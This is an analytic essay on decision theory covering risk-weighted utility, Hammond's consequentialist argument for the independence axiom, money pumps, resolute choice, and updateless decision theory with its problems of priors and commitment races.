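By Buchak's formula, gathering the evidence is worth −0.470, so she should avoid it. The evidence misleads her in the first and third rows, and she gives these possibilities more weight than a risk-neutral agent would. Campbell-Moore and Salow prove that cases like this exist for every smooth risk function with r(p) less than p whenever p is between 0 and 1. These cases arise when the evidence is weak. She would welcome evidence that settled whether X was true, because it would give her a perfect score.

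Choosing a policy for her actions doesn't help here, because the harm comes from the change in her credence and she has no further act to plan. The result still holds if her credences must follow the evidence. Campbell-Moore and Salow prove it for any updating rule that meets a few mild conditions, so it doesn't depend on her updating by conditional probability. One of these conditions is that evidence bearing on X must change her credence in X.

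The result disappears if she can choose her credences by policy too. She could then look at the evidence and keep a credence of 0.65 whatever it showed, for a score of −0.455. No other pair of planned credences scores higher. But she would be ignoring evidence she considers relevant, which violates the condition. Campbell-Moore and Salow mention a rule of this kind in a footnote and call it "custom-made" to avoid their conclusion. While a resolute gambler only acts against her present preference, a resolute believer has to report 65% confidence in something her evidence makes 60% or 70% likely, and it is hard to see why that number should count as her belief.

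### Sets of probabilities

A similar conflict can arise without a risk function, when an agent has no single prior. Grünwald and Halpern (2014), in *Making Decisions Using Sets of Probabilities*, study agents who consider a set of probability distributions possible and choose the option whose worst expected loss over that set is smallest (the minimax rule).

In an example by the statistician Peter Walley, someone tosses a fair coin twice, but the second toss may depend on the first in any way. The tosses might always match, for instance, or always differ. Before the first toss, the agent gives the second toss a probability of 1/2 of landing heads. After seeing the first toss, she can say only that this probability is somewhere between 0 and 1. Her uncertainty has grown whichever way the first toss landed, an effect known as dilation.

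Suppose she can pay 0.40 for a bet that pays 1 if the second toss lands heads. If she plans to bet however the first toss lands, she expects to gain 0.10 under every distribution in her set. But once she has seen the first toss, her worst expected result from betting is a loss of 0.40, so she refuses. She would therefore pay up to 0.10 not to see the first toss. If she chooses the policy of betting and keeps to it, she can look at the first toss without giving up the expected gain, as in the coin example.

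Whether she should keep to the policy of betting depends on what she is guarding against. Grünwald and Halpern describe two games between the agent and a bookie who chooses a distribution from her set. If the bookie must choose before the first toss, any distribution that makes heads unlikely on the second toss after one result makes it likely after the other, so the policy guarantees her the 0.10. If he can wait until the first toss has landed, he can make heads impossible on the second toss whatever the result. She should then refuse the bet, and her earlier calculation of 0.10 was wrong for this game.

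The agent should make the same choices in both games if the set of distributions is rectangular, a condition that Grünwald and Halpern take from the economists Larry Epstein and Martin Schneider. Roughly, a rectangular set contains every combination of its probabilities for the first observation with its conditional probabilities after each result. Walley's set is not rectangular. It allows a second head to be impossible after a first head or after a first tail, but not in both cases, because the second toss would then not be fair. If we add the missing combinations, the agent refuses the bet from the start, and seeing the first toss does her no harm.

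## Why keep to the plan? Dynamic consistency and independence

The agent who planned to gamble on heads loses nothing by looking at the coin if she then gambles as planned. But after seeing heads she would rather take the 3 units, and nothing stops her. Some decision theorists think she should keep to her plan anyway. Others think she should never have had such preferences, and they can cite a proof by the economist Peter Hammond.

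### Hammond's two premises

Hammond's *Consequentialist foundations for expected utility* (1988) studies how an agent should behave in decision trees of every shape. A small tree shows the core of the argument. With probability p, the agent gets to choose between lotteries L₁ and L₂. Otherwise she gets L₃.

If she gets to choose, L₃ is no longer possible, so by consequentialism she must choose between L₁ and L₂ as if L₃ had never been part of the tree.

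Dynamic consistency requires this choice to agree with the plan she judged best at the outset. A plan to take L₁ gives her the mixture {L₁, p; L₃, 1 − p}, and a plan to take L₂ gives her {L₂, p; L₃, 1 − p}. So she must satisfy the independence axiom, preferring the mixture with L₁ beforehand exactly when she would prefer L₁ on reaching the choice, whatever L₃ and p are.

The argument also assumes that she judges a plan only by the chances it gives her of each consequence. Hammond uses slightly different terms. He requires behaviour in any part of a tree to be the same as if that part were the whole tree, which is roughly what this report calls consequentialism. He uses "consequentialist" only for behaviour whose results don't depend on the tree's structure, a condition that takes the place of dynamic consistency in his argument. Behaviour that meets both conditions and is continuous must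 maximize expected utility.

As Sarin and Wakker note, this result made it clear that a naive use of other theories leads to inconsistent choices, and several authors then looked for better ways to apply those theories in stages. Anyone who wants to keep preferences that violate independence has to give up one of the two premises.

### Money pumps

The usual defense of the premises is to show what happens to people who violate independence. In *Money-Pump Arguments*, Gustafsson (2022) describes a money pump as a situation in which an otherwise rational agent pays for something she could have kept for free, even though she knew in advance what choices she would face.

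Suppose the agent in the coin example starts with the safe plan, which gives her 3 units on heads and 10 on tails. Before the toss, someone offers to exchange it for the plan to gamble, for a fee of 0.05. The exchange raises the value of her position from 4.75 to 4.852 − 0.05 = 4.802, so she pays. If the coin lands heads, he offers her the 3 units back for another 0.05. She now values the gamble at only 2.688, so she pays again. She ends up with 2.90 on heads or 9.95 on tails, instead of the 3 or 10 she would have had by keeping the safe plan.

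She makes this mistake if she chooses myopically, or if she compares complete plans at the outset without asking whether she will carry out the one she picks. A sophisticated chooser foresees that she would buy back the 3 units, which makes the first exchange worth only 2.90 + 0.25 × 7.05 = 4.66, so she declines it.

*On The Independence Axiom* (2026), a LessWrong post by Ihor, originally claimed that sophisticated choosers are therefore immune to money pumps. Elliott Thornley pointed out in a comment that this is false on the usual definition, and Ihor added a correction. A pump that Gustafsson describes shows why. This time the agent starts with the plan to gamble. Before the toss, she can pay 0.05 to make the gamble binding. If she doesn't pay and the coin lands heads, someone will offer to swap the gamble for the 3 units at no charge. She knows she would accept, so not paying is worth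 4.75 to her, while paying is worth 4.802. She pays, and gets what she would have had by declining both offers, minus 0.05.

Her decision to pay is sensible, given what she expects to do on heads. Gustafsson's target is the preferences that made it sensible.

Another reader of the post thought an exploiter could take everything a sophisticated chooser owns by repeatedly selling her an incentive to keep a promise and then cancelling it with a new offer. But this works only if each new offer surprises her, and the reader conceded that any agent loses money if she is wrong every time. In Gustafsson's pump, she knows all the offers from the start.

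The Allais preferences, for L1 (the sure $1 million) over L2 and for L4 over L3, allow a simple version of the pump. Suppose you will get L3 if a coin lands heads and L2 if it lands tails. After the toss, you can pay $1,000 to exchange L3 for L4, or L2 for L1. With Allais preferences, you would probably pay in either case.

Yet your overall chances are the same with or without the exchanges: 5% for $5 million, 50% for $1 million and 45% for nothing. Before the toss, you would therefore rather pay $500 to someone who promises not to offer you the exchanges, even though you could decline every offer and pay nothing.

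Few people will ever meet such an exploiter. Gustafsson relies on the principle that if some possible situation would force a person with certain preferences to act irrationally, those preferences are irrational in every situation. One of Ihor's readers doubted this principle, because a money pump may limit how you can choose over a sequence of offers without determining what you should choose when you face only one.

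The coin example shows which premise each kind of chooser gives up:

| Chooser | What she does | Premise she gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Myopic | Plans to gamble on heads, then takes the 3 | Dynamic consistency |
| Sophisticated | Expects to take the 3 on heads, and does | Dynamic consistency |
| Resolute | Plans to gamble on heads, and does | Consequentialism |

A sophisticated chooser carries out whatever plan she forms, but this doesn't make her dynamically consistent. Dynamic consistency compares her choices with the plan she would commit to if she could, and she would commit to the gamble. Ihor thinks that carrying out her plans is enough to satisfy both premises, but if she did satisfy both, Hammond's proof would rule out her preferences.

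### Do past risks still count?

The philosopher Edward McClennen argued for resolute choice in *Rationality and Dynamic Choice* (1990). One argument for it is that a resolute chooser does better by her own standards. She can expect 4.852, and nobody can sell her protection against her own later choices. If someone offers her the 3 units after heads, she refuses.

The economist Mark Machina defended the same behaviour in a 1989 article by questioning what she prefers after heads. Under consequentialism, she evaluates the gamble as though she had never had a chance of 10. Machina thought an agent who cares about her risk as a whole should keep counting the risks she has already run. If she does this, she still sees the gamble as adding a 10% chance of nothing to the whole arrangement, not 20%. She compares 4.852 with 4.75 after the toss, as she did before it, and does not want to switch.

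Machina's best-known example, which *Risk* retells, is about a mother with one treat and two children, Abbie and Ben. She would rather toss a coin for it than give it to either child outright. The sensible thing is to stop after one toss, because both children have had a fair chance. But if only what is still possible matters, she is back where she started whichever child wins. She should then toss again every time, and neither child ever gets the treat.

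A defender of Hammond's premises can count the fair chance as part of the outcome. "Abbie gets the treat after a fair toss" is then a different outcome from "Abbie simply gets the treat", so the mother can satisfy both premises. It is less clear whether the gambler's outcomes can be distinguished in the same way. Gustafsson allows us to distinguish two outcomes only if a rational person could prefer one to the other. Fairness seems to pass this test, since Ben could complain if he had never had a chance. It is harder to say why the lost 10 units would matter to someone who knows the coin has landed heads.

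Gustafsson finds six versions of resolute choice in the literature and rejects them all. In the simplest, the agent prefers the 3 units after heads but gambles anyway. Gustafsson considers this irrational if her preference already takes into account everything she cares about. The agent might reply that she is better off than she would have been without the plan. That was a good reason to adopt the plan, but after heads her alternative to gambling is to take the 3 units, which she prefers.

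She might instead change her preferences when she adopts the plan, so that she wants to gamble when the time comes. Gustafsson answers that this abandons the preferences she was supposed to be defending. Changing them is also an extra option that the original problem didn't include, and its drawbacks might outweigh its benefits. The same applies if adopting a plan makes her unable to break it, though people generally seem able to break their plans.

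Two further versions appeal to a wish to be steadfast. If she has such a wish, it belongs among her ordinary preferences, and "gambling as planned" becomes a different outcome from "gambling". But Gustafsson sees no reason for her to care whether she keeps to the plan once her reasons for making it no longer apply. He also rejects avoiding exploitation for its own sake as a reason, because an opportunity she has already lost is a sunk cost. In the last version, she keeps to a plan unless she prefers to depart from it, which doesn't help here because she does prefer to depart.

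When Thornley raised these objections, Ihor answered, much as Machina would, that the agent's preference is about the whole course of events and never changes, so she neither acts against it nor revises it. This is a good answer to the charge that she acts against her own preferences. But it doesn't explain why, after the coin lands heads, she should still care what would have happened on tails, so it won't help people who find that baffling.

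*Money Pump with Foresight* (2000) takes a position in between. It accepts that nobody can exploit a resolute chooser but denies that rationality requires resoluteness, on the grounds that the rationality of actions is local, not global. On this view, an agent can fall victim to a money pump without making a single irrational choice.

### Does updatelessness undermine expected utility?

An updateless agent automatically rejects consequentialism. In December 2022 the mathematician Scott Garrabrant concluded from this that expected utility maximization is a mistake. In a comment that *On The Independence Axiom* quotes at length, he claims that every argument for utility he knows of assumes that people who make an observation stop caring about the possibilities it rules out. The money pumps do rely on this assumption. The coin agent gives up her gamble only because, after heads, she no longer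 takes tails into account. If she continues to take tails into account, the pumps give her no reason to satisfy the independence axiom.

Garrabrant gives the example of a married couple, Alice and Bob. If they had to choose between Atlanta and Boston, they would move to Boston, because Bob prefers Boston more strongly than Alice prefers Atlanta. Then Bob learns that he has an 80% chance of a job in California, which he would like far more than either city. They agree to go to California if he gets the job and to Atlanta if he doesn't, because Bob already gains so much from the chance of California. Mixing each city with the same chance of California reverses their preference between them, which violates independence. If the job falls through, they go to Atlanta as agreed and won't pay to switch to Boston.

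Vladimir Nesov, who devised counterfactual mugging, replied that a decision can be coherent or incoherent only with other decisions. The axioms restrict how an agent's choices from different sets of lotteries fit together. But an agent that chooses one policy for everything chooses only once, from one set, so it has no other decision to be coherent with. To ask what it would choose from a smaller set, we have to imagine that someone has forbidden most of its policies and that it has updated on this fact. Nesov did not take this as a victory for Garrabrant, because he thought that some kind of coherence must have a place in decision theory and that pure updatelessness has no account of it. He concluded that expected utility was no more a mistake than updatelessness was.

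Benja Fallenstein had already argued in 2012 that an agent choosing among complete plans must satisfy the independence axiom. In her post, a perfectly rational genie acts on your behalf. It considers every policy, meaning a lookup table that specifies what to do in every situation, and picks the one that best satisfies your preferences. Fallenstein compares independence to a rule about evidence. If one result of an experiment would make a course of action look better to you, and the other would make it look no worse, you should already think better of it.

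The coin agent breaks this rule. After heads she prefers the safe plan to the plan to gamble, and after tails she is indifferent between them, yet beforehand she prefers to gamble. She would reply that her preference after heads leaves out half of what she was choosing. Fallenstein presents the rule as equivalent to the independence axiom, so someone who rejects one has little reason to accept the other. Still, Fallenstein's genie example shows that an agent can choose among complete policies and satisfy independence.

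Updatelessness therefore neither requires nor forbids the axiom. Each policy gives the agent a lottery over outcomes, with probabilities from the agent's prior. To be updateless, the agent only has to pick the policy whose lottery it likes best and keep to it. It can rank the lotteries by expected utility, as Clippy does, or by Buchak's formula, as the coin agent does. Ihor says in a later comment that the question of how to evaluate a distribution over outcomes is orthogonal to the question of how to work out which distribution an action leads to. This makes it hard to accept his claim that research on updateless decision theory points towards rejecting the axiom.

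The two subjects share some history. Wei Dai says in a comment on the same post that updateless decision theory grew partly out of his 2009 observation that uncertainty about one's own place in the world doesn't satisfy independence. When he wrote up the theory two months later, he used expected utility for mathematical uncertainty only as a placeholder. He believes nobody has yet found what should replace it.

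In practice, an agent who chooses policies for long stretches of her life may come close to maximizing expected utility. Stuart Armstrong showed in 2009 that someone who isn't risk-loving should pay attention mostly to averages if she faces many independent lotteries whose results vary within limits and add up. For example, an even chance of winning 3 units or losing 1 is worth −1 + 0.25 × 4 = 0 to the coin agent, so she is indifferent to it. But if she evaluates a hundred such bets on separate coins as a single policy, they are worth about 89 by Buchak's formula, close to their expected utility of 100. Ihor objects that gains often compound instead of adding up, and Armstrong's result doesn't cover such cases.

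### Paying in counterfactual mugging

Someone can pay in counterfactual mugging without violating independence. Paying looks like a violation because you prefer keeping $100 to losing it, but you also prefer a policy of paying, which mixes that loss with whatever happens on heads.

The independence axiom applies only if both mixtures contain the same third lottery, and here they don't. On heads, you get $10,000 if your policy is to pay and nothing if it is to refuse. So you are comparing an even chance of gaining $10,000 or losing $100 with a certain $0. An agent that maximizes expected utility takes the gamble, and the axiom does not forbid it.

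Paying does conflict with consequentialism, because your answer after tails depends on a reward that is no longer possible. So an agent can reject one of Hammond's premises and still satisfy independence. Hammond's trees cannot represent Omega, because each branch leads to fixed consequences, whatever the agent would have done on the other branches.

### An agent that maximizes growth

*On The Independence Axiom* compares the axiom to Euclid's parallel postulate, which mathematicians tried for centuries to prove before discovering that consistent geometries can do without it. Ihor correctly points out that Hammond's two premises imply independence but that an agent can avoid exploitation without both, as the resolute chooser does. The post's main example of a rational agent that violates the axiom is less convincing.

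The example comes from ergodicity economics, a research programme associated with the physicist Ole Peters. Its agents maximize the growth rate of their wealth over time. Suppose a coin toss adds 50% to your stake or takes away 40%. On average you gain 5% of the stake. But if you stake everything each time, one win and one loss leave you with 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9 of what you had, and in the long run you will almost certainly lose nearly all your wealth. An agent who maximizes growth stakes a quarter of her wealth each time, so one win and one loss leave her with 1.125 × 0.9 = 1.0125 of what she had.

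Ihor claims that such an agent violates independence because the function she uses to evaluate bets depends on her circumstances. She uses the logarithm of wealth when gains compound, and wealth itself when they add up. A commenter objected that someone whose utility is always the logarithm of her final wealth would make the same choices, and that she satisfies independence by definition. This person also stakes a quarter on the coin above. Her preferences stay the same even when her circumstances lead her to change her policy.

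Ihor replied that the two agents differ when gains add up. Suppose each has $100 and is offered a bet with an even chance of winning $60 or losing $50. The growth maximizer would accept, because she gains $5 on average. The agent with logarithmic utility would decline, because 160 × 50 is less than 100 × 100. The commenter answered that the agents agree when bets are small relative to their wealth (both would accept this bet if they had $10,000), and that for large bets logarithmic utility is the better guide to growth.

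This exchange shows that the growth maximizer doesn't always have logarithmic utility, but not that she violates independence. To violate independence, she would have to reverse her preference between two lotteries when each is mixed with the same third one. Ihor says she does, if the third lottery changes how her wealth grows. But he also says that she cares about both how her wealth grows and how much she ends up with, in which case the outcomes may not be the same before and after the mixing. Another commenter suspected that the theory violates completeness instead, because it has no common scale for bets that compound and bets that add up.

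Even if the growth maximizer violates independence, it doesn't follow that she is resolute. Sticking to her plans doesn't show this either, since every dynamically consistent agent does so, including expected utility maximizers. As another commenter pointed out, the post needs a case in which she keeps to a plan even though she would choose differently if she looked only at what lies ahead.

### The bomb in the left-hand box

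The strongest objection to updateless action is that an updateless agent sometimes knowingly accepts a loss for the sake of a possibility it knows to be unreal. This objection does not depend on attitudes to risk. In counterfactual mugging the loss is only $100, but the philosopher William MacAskill described a case with a greater loss in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (2019).

You face two open boxes and must take one. The left box contains a live bomb, and if you take it you will burn slowly to death. The right box is empty, but taking it costs $100. A long-dead predictor simulated you to find out which you would choose. She put a bomb in Left if she predicted you would take Right, and otherwise put nothing in it. She errs only once in a trillion trillion times. As *reframing lesswrong style decision theory as commitment* restates the case, you are the only person left in the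 universe and will never face another predictor, so you can't gain anything later from being the sort of person who takes Left.

Functional decision theory recommends taking Left. MacAskill thinks this violates a principle any plausible theory should satisfy, that when you face no uncertainty you should do whatever has the highest utility. You can see the bomb, and you can save your life for only $100.

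The defence starts from the policies you could have had before the predictor made her prediction. If she predicts what you would do on seeing a bomb, there are two:

| Policy on seeing a bomb in Left | If the predictor is right | If the predictor is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Take Left | Left is empty, and you take it for free | You burn to death |
| Take Right | You pay $100 | Left is empty, and you take it for free |

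If dying is as bad for you as losing D dollars, a policy of taking Left costs D/10²⁴ dollars on average, and taking Right costs almost exactly $100. Left is the better policy unless D is more than 10²⁶. *A Defense of Functional Decision Theory* stresses that people with this policy almost never see a bomb. In all but one of a trillion trillion cases, they keep both their lives and their $100. It also quotes Vaniver, who compares judging the theory by the remaining case to pointing at people who boarded a plane that crashed.

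The comparison is only partly fair. Boarding the plane was reasonable, but the passengers can do nothing once it starts to fall, whereas you can still take Right. MacAskill doesn't dispute that a policy of taking Left would be good to have, but he denies that this is a reason to take Left when the bomb is there. In a review of functional decision theory, Schwarz traces the dispute to Yudkowsky and Soares's view that we should judge a pattern of behaviour by how good it is for the agent. People who judge each act by its consequences will find the policy's value irrelevant, just as Gustafsson finds the gambler's plan irrelevant after heads.

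However, ignoring what you would have done in other circumstances can also leave you worse off whatever happens. One of Ihor's readers described a variant in which Omega tosses a coin, tells you how it landed and asks you for $1 either way. If Omega has predicted that you would have refused after the other result, you lose much more. Paying now can't affect that prediction, so an agent that looks only at what is still possible refuses after either result, and suffers the large loss whichever way the coin lands. An agent that pays after both results loses only $1. Because the policy of paying helps in both cases, this example supports updateless action better than counterfactual mugging does. It doesn't support taking Left when you can see the bomb, since you get nothing in return.

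What an updateless agent does about the bomb also depends on how sure it was of the story beforehand. Suppose it gave a probability of 1 in 10,000 to someone putting a bomb in Left whatever the predictor said, and valued its life at $10 million. A policy of taking Left would then cost about $1,000 on average, and taking Right only about $100, so the agent takes Right. If the probability were 1 in a million, Left would cost about $10, so the agent would take Left even when it saw the bomb, and burn. Seeing the bomb would make an updating agent much more suspicious of the story, but an updateless agent keeps using its original probability.

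## Which prior should the policy be judged by?

An updateless agent's choice about the bomb depended on how likely it had thought the story was before it saw the boxes. All its decisions depend on its prior in this way, so an agent with a bad prior can faithfully follow a bad policy.

The agent still responds to what it sees. In Dai's urn example, it responded to the first ball just as an updating agent would. But when it compares policies, it never revises the weights it gives to possible worlds, and this changes what it does in cases like counterfactual mugging.

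### When paying stops being worthwhile

In counterfactual mugging, let h be the prior probability of heads. A policy of paying is worth

10,000h − 100(1 − h) = 10,100h − 100

dollars, so it is better than refusing if h is greater than 1/101, or about 1%.

| Prior probability of heads | Value of a policy of paying |
|---|---|
| 50% | $4,950 |
| 10% | $910 |
| 1% | $1 |
| 0.1% | −$89.90 |

Suppose the agent's prior gives equal chances to a fair coin and to a weighted one that lands heads once in a thousand tosses. The coin lands tails, and the agent inspects it and finds it is weighted. Whether the agent still pays depends on what Omega rewards. If the reward depends only on what the agent would do after tails with the same kind of coin, the best policy is to pay if the coin is fair and refuse if it is weighted.

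But Omega might reward only agents that would pay regardless of what they learned about the coin. A policy with an exception for weighted coins would then earn nothing even when the coin was fair. The prior gives heads a probability of about 25%, so paying in every case has an expected value of about $2,430. The agent therefore hands over $100 even though it can see that the coin is weighted. If fair coins are in fact so rare that heads had less than a 1% chance, the policy was a mistake from the start, but the agent will keep paying regardless of what it learns about the coin.

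### The same coin every week

Demski's *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* (2024) describes a version in which Omega comes back every week and asks for another $100 because of the same coin toss. If the coin had landed heads, Omega would have paid you $10,000 for every week you would have paid after tails. By the prior, each payment is as good a deal as the first, so an updateless agent pays forever. After a hundred weeks it has spent $10,000 on a toss it knew all along had come up tails. Demski suspects that many people who would happily pay once would feel like fools by then.

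That feeling is a weak argument, since the case for paying is the same every week. Demski's other example is more troubling. Suppose your prior gave a 50% chance to your living in Lizard World instead of on Earth. The lizards there value updating for its own sake and reward you if your policy is to act as an updating agent would. You turn out to be on Earth, where Omega asks you for $100. If the lizards' reward is worth more than the $4,950 you could expect from Omega's game, you should refuse to pay according to your prior, even though you can see that there are no lizards.

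Lizard World is far less likely than 50%. If its probability were one in a million, the reward would have to be worth about $4.95 billion to have the same effect, but an imaginary reward can be arbitrarily large unless utilities have an upper limit. An agent also needs a broad prior to learn what kind of world it lives in, and a broad prior gives some weight to many strange worlds. An updateless agent with such a prior may therefore act for the sake of worlds it has good reason to think are unreal.

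Demski considers the possible reply that an updateless agent gives up something in the actual world only when it has a good reason. Demski answers that a reason according to the prior is good only if the prior is good. When people discuss counterfactual mugging, they assume that the coin is fair and that the agent knew this beforehand.

Alice can believe that Bob's probabilities are more accurate than hers without knowing what his are, because he has seen more of the evidence. She can trust her own later beliefs over her present ones for the same reason. Both cases count against the critic's other claim, that an agent must trust its own prior.

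An updateless agent would be content to stay as it is, but that doesn't help either. Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025), in *Understanding Trust*, prove that a UDT 1.1 agent never strictly prefers a policy of modifying itself if its payoff depends only on its outward behaviour. They find this result unsatisfying because the agent makes all its choices in one calculation and never has to trust a later self whose choices it can't predict. The proof also evaluates every policy by the agent's own prior, so it applies equally to an agent that believes in the lizards.

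### Can a prior be wrong?

Some people would deny that the agent has made any mistake. In updateless decision theory, the weight of a world can be read as a measure of how much the agent cares about what happens there, rather than how likely the world is to be real. On this reading, an agent that refuses Omega for the lizards' sake has unusual concerns but no false beliefs.

Vanessa Kosoy, who is developing a different mathematical theory of agents, thinks the choice of prior is bound to be partly subjective. The more weight a prior gives to a world, the better the agent will do in that world, and no prior does best in every world. Dai had told her that he would find an arbitrary choice unsatisfying.

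Demski thinks we are still working out which prior we endorse, and that an agent in this position should not bind itself to its first attempt. This seems right, at least for people. Someone who learned that her prior had given half its weight to Lizard World would want to correct it rather than conclude that she cared deeply about lizards.

### Commitment races

Bad priors are especially dangerous when several agents make commitments. Kokotajlo (2019), in *The Commitment Races problem*, uses the game of Chicken, in which two drivers speed towards each other and each can swerve or go straight. With invented payoffs, the game looks like this (A's payoff comes first):

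| | B swerves | B goes straight |
|---|---|---|
| A swerves | 2, 2 | 1, 3 |
| A goes straight | 3, 1 | −10, −10 |

If A throws her steering wheel out of the window and B sees it, B does best to swerve, and A gets 3. If A plans to watch B and respond sensibly, B can throw out his wheel first, and A will swerve. So each driver gains by committing before learning what the other has done.

Suppose A thinks B will, with probability c, commit to going straight without looking at what she does. Otherwise, B will swerve if she commits, and both will swerve if neither commits. Her expected payoff is 3(1 − c) − 10c = 3 − 13c if she commits and 2(1 − c) + c = 2 − c if she waits, so she should commit if c is less than 1/12. If each driver thinks there is a 5% chance that the other will commit without looking, both commit and they crash. Each made the best choice by their own prior, but looking first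 would have prevented the crash.

The race doesn't have to take place in ordinary time, because an agent can learn what another will do by thinking about it. Kokotajlo points out that this creates an incentive to commit before thinking very much. He compares becoming updateless to making a large number of commitments at once. When he first heard of the idea, he resolved to be updateless from then on, but he was later glad that he had been unable to bind himself.

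The danger remains even when agents have good intentions. In another of his examples, two agents each decide to punish anyone who demands more than a fair share, but they define fairness slightly differently. When they meet years later, each regards the other as a bully, and they go to war.

In February 2024 Martín Soto, who had worked on these questions with Demski, argued that the trade-off between using information and ignoring it is probably fundamental. If you let your action depend on what you learn about someone, you can respond well to what they do, but they can also exploit your response. Ignoring the information protects you from this, but you may then act on a mistaken belief. You have to use your prior to decide which information to use, because a decision made after learning everything would itself depend on what you had learned. Agents with different priors may settle on policies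 that clash, so Soto doubted that even very intelligent agents would reliably coordinate by being updateless.

### Replies to the argument

Yudkowsky disputed the description of an updateless agent as afraid to learn. In his view, such an agent responds to new information as its past self would have wanted, so it never needs to stay ignorant. Soto agreed that the agent can always look at new information. But its past self still has to decide which observations should change its actions, and may decide badly.

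Another reader suggested that an agent could keep improving its policy as it had more time to think, and always act on the best one found so far. This would correct errors of calculation but not the prior, because the agent would still use the prior to judge which policy was best. It would also come too late for an agent that had already made an irreversible commitment, such as throwing out the steering wheel in a game of chicken.

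The same reader proposed that a driver who sees the other commit should sometimes go straight anyway, just often enough to remove the gain from bullying. In the table above, if B goes straight with probability s after A commits, A expects 3 − 13s. If s is greater than 1/13, or about 8%, this is less than the 2 she would get if both swerved. At s = 1/13, B expects about 0.15, compared with the 1 he would get by always swerving. The threat works only if A foresees it before she commits, and A may disagree with B about who is bullying whom.

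In April 2025 a LessWrong post, *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (ASI means artificial superintelligence), proposed a simpler solution, which was to avoid simulating the other side until you have made your own commitment. Within days its author reported a potentially fatal flaw, and then claimed only that the proposal might stop small conflicts between commitments from turning into disasters.

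### Dai's later doubts

By September 2023, Dai was no longer sure that updateless decision theory was on the right track. He listed seven problems, including commitment races, and knew of no definitive solution to any of them. The theory had at first seemed a clear advance because it dealt with several puzzles at once, but he now thought its main lesson might be that decision theory is more puzzling than anyone had realized. Kosoy disagreed that the problems were wide open and expected her own approach to solve them.

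One of the seven concerns a population of mostly updateless agents and a few causal ones, who are paired to play a one-shot prisoner's dilemma without knowing which kind of agent they face. Suppose 90% are updateless, and use the payoffs from the earlier example: 2 each if both cooperate, 1 each if both defect, and, if only one defects, 3 for the defector and 0 for the cooperator. The updateless agents cooperate because they would get only 1 each if they all defected, and their expected payoff is 0.9 × 2 = 1.8. The causal agents defect and expect 0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × 1 = 2.8.

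A causal agent in this population has no reason to become updateless. Dai thought this weakened a major argument for updateless decision theory, that agents who start with other theories would want to adopt it. One reader replied that an agent always benefits when others mistakenly think its choices are linked to theirs, just as it benefits from being able to cheat unnoticed. That explains the causal agents' advantage but doesn't give them a reason to switch.

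### Partly updateless agents

Several proposals let an agent change its prior in some ways without updating on everything it sees. *Open-minded updatelessness* (Macé, Clifton and Kollin, 2023) considers agents that haven't thought of every possibility. When such an agent becomes aware of a new possibility, it sets a new prior that includes it, and then asks which plan would have been best by that prior. Because this isn't ordinary updating, an agent that learns a coin landed tails still gives weight to the possibility of heads when it compares plans.

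A reader objected that any way of revoking a commitment gives up some of its value. Macé and colleagues answered that the agent loses nothing in the relevant sense, because it does what it would have planned if it had been aware then of everything it is aware of now. The weak point of this answer is the reconstructed prior, since it is unclear how much probability the agent should have given to something it had never thought of.

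Demski discusses a different rule, under which the agent updates on every fact after a delay. In the weekly mugging, it would pay for a while and then stop. If it stopped after 20 weeks, it would have lost $2,000 on tails and won $200,000 on heads. This limits how long a bad prior can do harm, but the agent gives up every later payment that its original prior favoured. Demski offers the rule mainly to show what updateless agents lack, and does not endorse it as a requirement of rationality.

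Demski's *Geometric UDT* followed in November 2025 with a more exact proposal. In its example, a machine is supposed to give humans what they value, which is equally likely to be rainbows or puppies. Filling the world with rainbows is worth 100 if humans value rainbows, and filling it with puppies is worth 90 if they value puppies. The wrong choice is worth nothing. The machine will find out within seconds which they value, so one would expect it to wait.

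An updateless machine does wait if each hypothesis about human values concerns only the world in which it is true. But people may also care about what happens in merely possible worlds. If each hypothesis counts both worlds equally, the best policy changes:

| Policy | Value if only the actual world counts | Value if both worlds count |
|---|---|---|
| Always make rainbows | 50 | 100 |
| Always make puppies | 45 | 90 |
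| Make whichever humans value | 95 | 95 |

In the last column, the machine makes rainbows even after learning that humans value puppies.

Demski's solution treats the hypotheses as parties to a negotiation. If they can't agree, the machine does what an updating agent would do. Otherwise it uses the Nash bargaining solution, choosing the policy that maximizes the product of the parties' gains over that fallback. Here neither side can gain unless the other loses, so the machine can keep to the fallback and make whichever product humans value. In general, the chosen policy is still the best one by some prior, but it may not be the prior the agent began with. Demski calls the new prior "fair" and the original "honest".

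One reader thought that always making rainbows was the right answer if humans cared about both worlds equally. Demski replied that the even odds represent ignorance about what humans value, and that if they value puppies, a universe of rainbows is a catastrophe the machine could have avoided. Demski also acknowledges a technical weakness in the proposal. If two hypotheses assign exactly opposite utilities, a policy can do better under one only by doing worse under the other, so the rule can't recognize an improvement even when it is better under all the other hypotheses.

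The result also depends on what counts as a hypothesis. If heads and tails are separate hypotheses in counterfactual mugging, paying loses $100 under tails with nothing in return, so the agent refuses. If "the coin is fair" is a single hypothesis covering both results, paying has an expected value of $4,950 under it, so the agent pays. Someone still has to decide which kinds of uncertainty the agent should be updateless about.

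### Offers that Clippy has not foreseen

In the double bet, Clippy should refuse B1 if the chance of being offered B2 is above one half. Suppose his prior puts this chance at 20%, but the bookmaker offers B2 to 80% of her customers. He accepts B1, which has an expected value of 4.5, though refusing would have had an expected value of 4.8. An updating Clippy with the same prior makes the same mistake.

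Both kinds of Clippy can correct the mistake if they can first watch the bookmaker deal with other customers and their prior allows for different kinds of bookmaker. An updateless Clippy can adopt a policy of refusing B1 if he sees that most customers get a second offer. Nothing he does after seeing this affects his payoff in a world where he sees something else, so his best policy is to act on the evidence exactly as he would if he updated.

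Neither kind can plan properly for an offer he has never imagined. *Kuhn's Theorem for Games of the Extensive Form with Unawareness* (2025) deals with players who don't know at the outset all the actions that will be available, so they can form only partial strategies. Clippy may suspect that his list of offers is incomplete. *Unintended Consequences* (2026) models an agent who knows that she is unaware of something but not what it is, so she can't give each missed possibility a small probability.

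Clippy could make a rough allowance for unknown offers. Refusing B1 lowers his expected utility by 0.5, so he should refuse if the chance of an offer that requires his 16 paperclips, multiplied by the expected utility it would add, is more than 0.5. But he has to guess both numbers, and being updateless doesn't help him guess.

He could also revise his prior after a surprise, as Macé and colleagues suggest, but this helps only with the parts of a plan he has not yet carried out. If he has already accepted B1 when the bookmaker first mentions B2, he may realize he should have refused, but he can't undo it. Suppose instead that he had planned to give the predictor a paperclip if he lost B1, and it had never occurred to him that she might be a fraud. After losing, he hears that four out of five such predictors never give the reward. Under the revised prior, a policy of giving her the paperclip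 would have raised his expected utility after a win by only 0.2 and lowered his utility after a loss by 0.27, so he keeps it.

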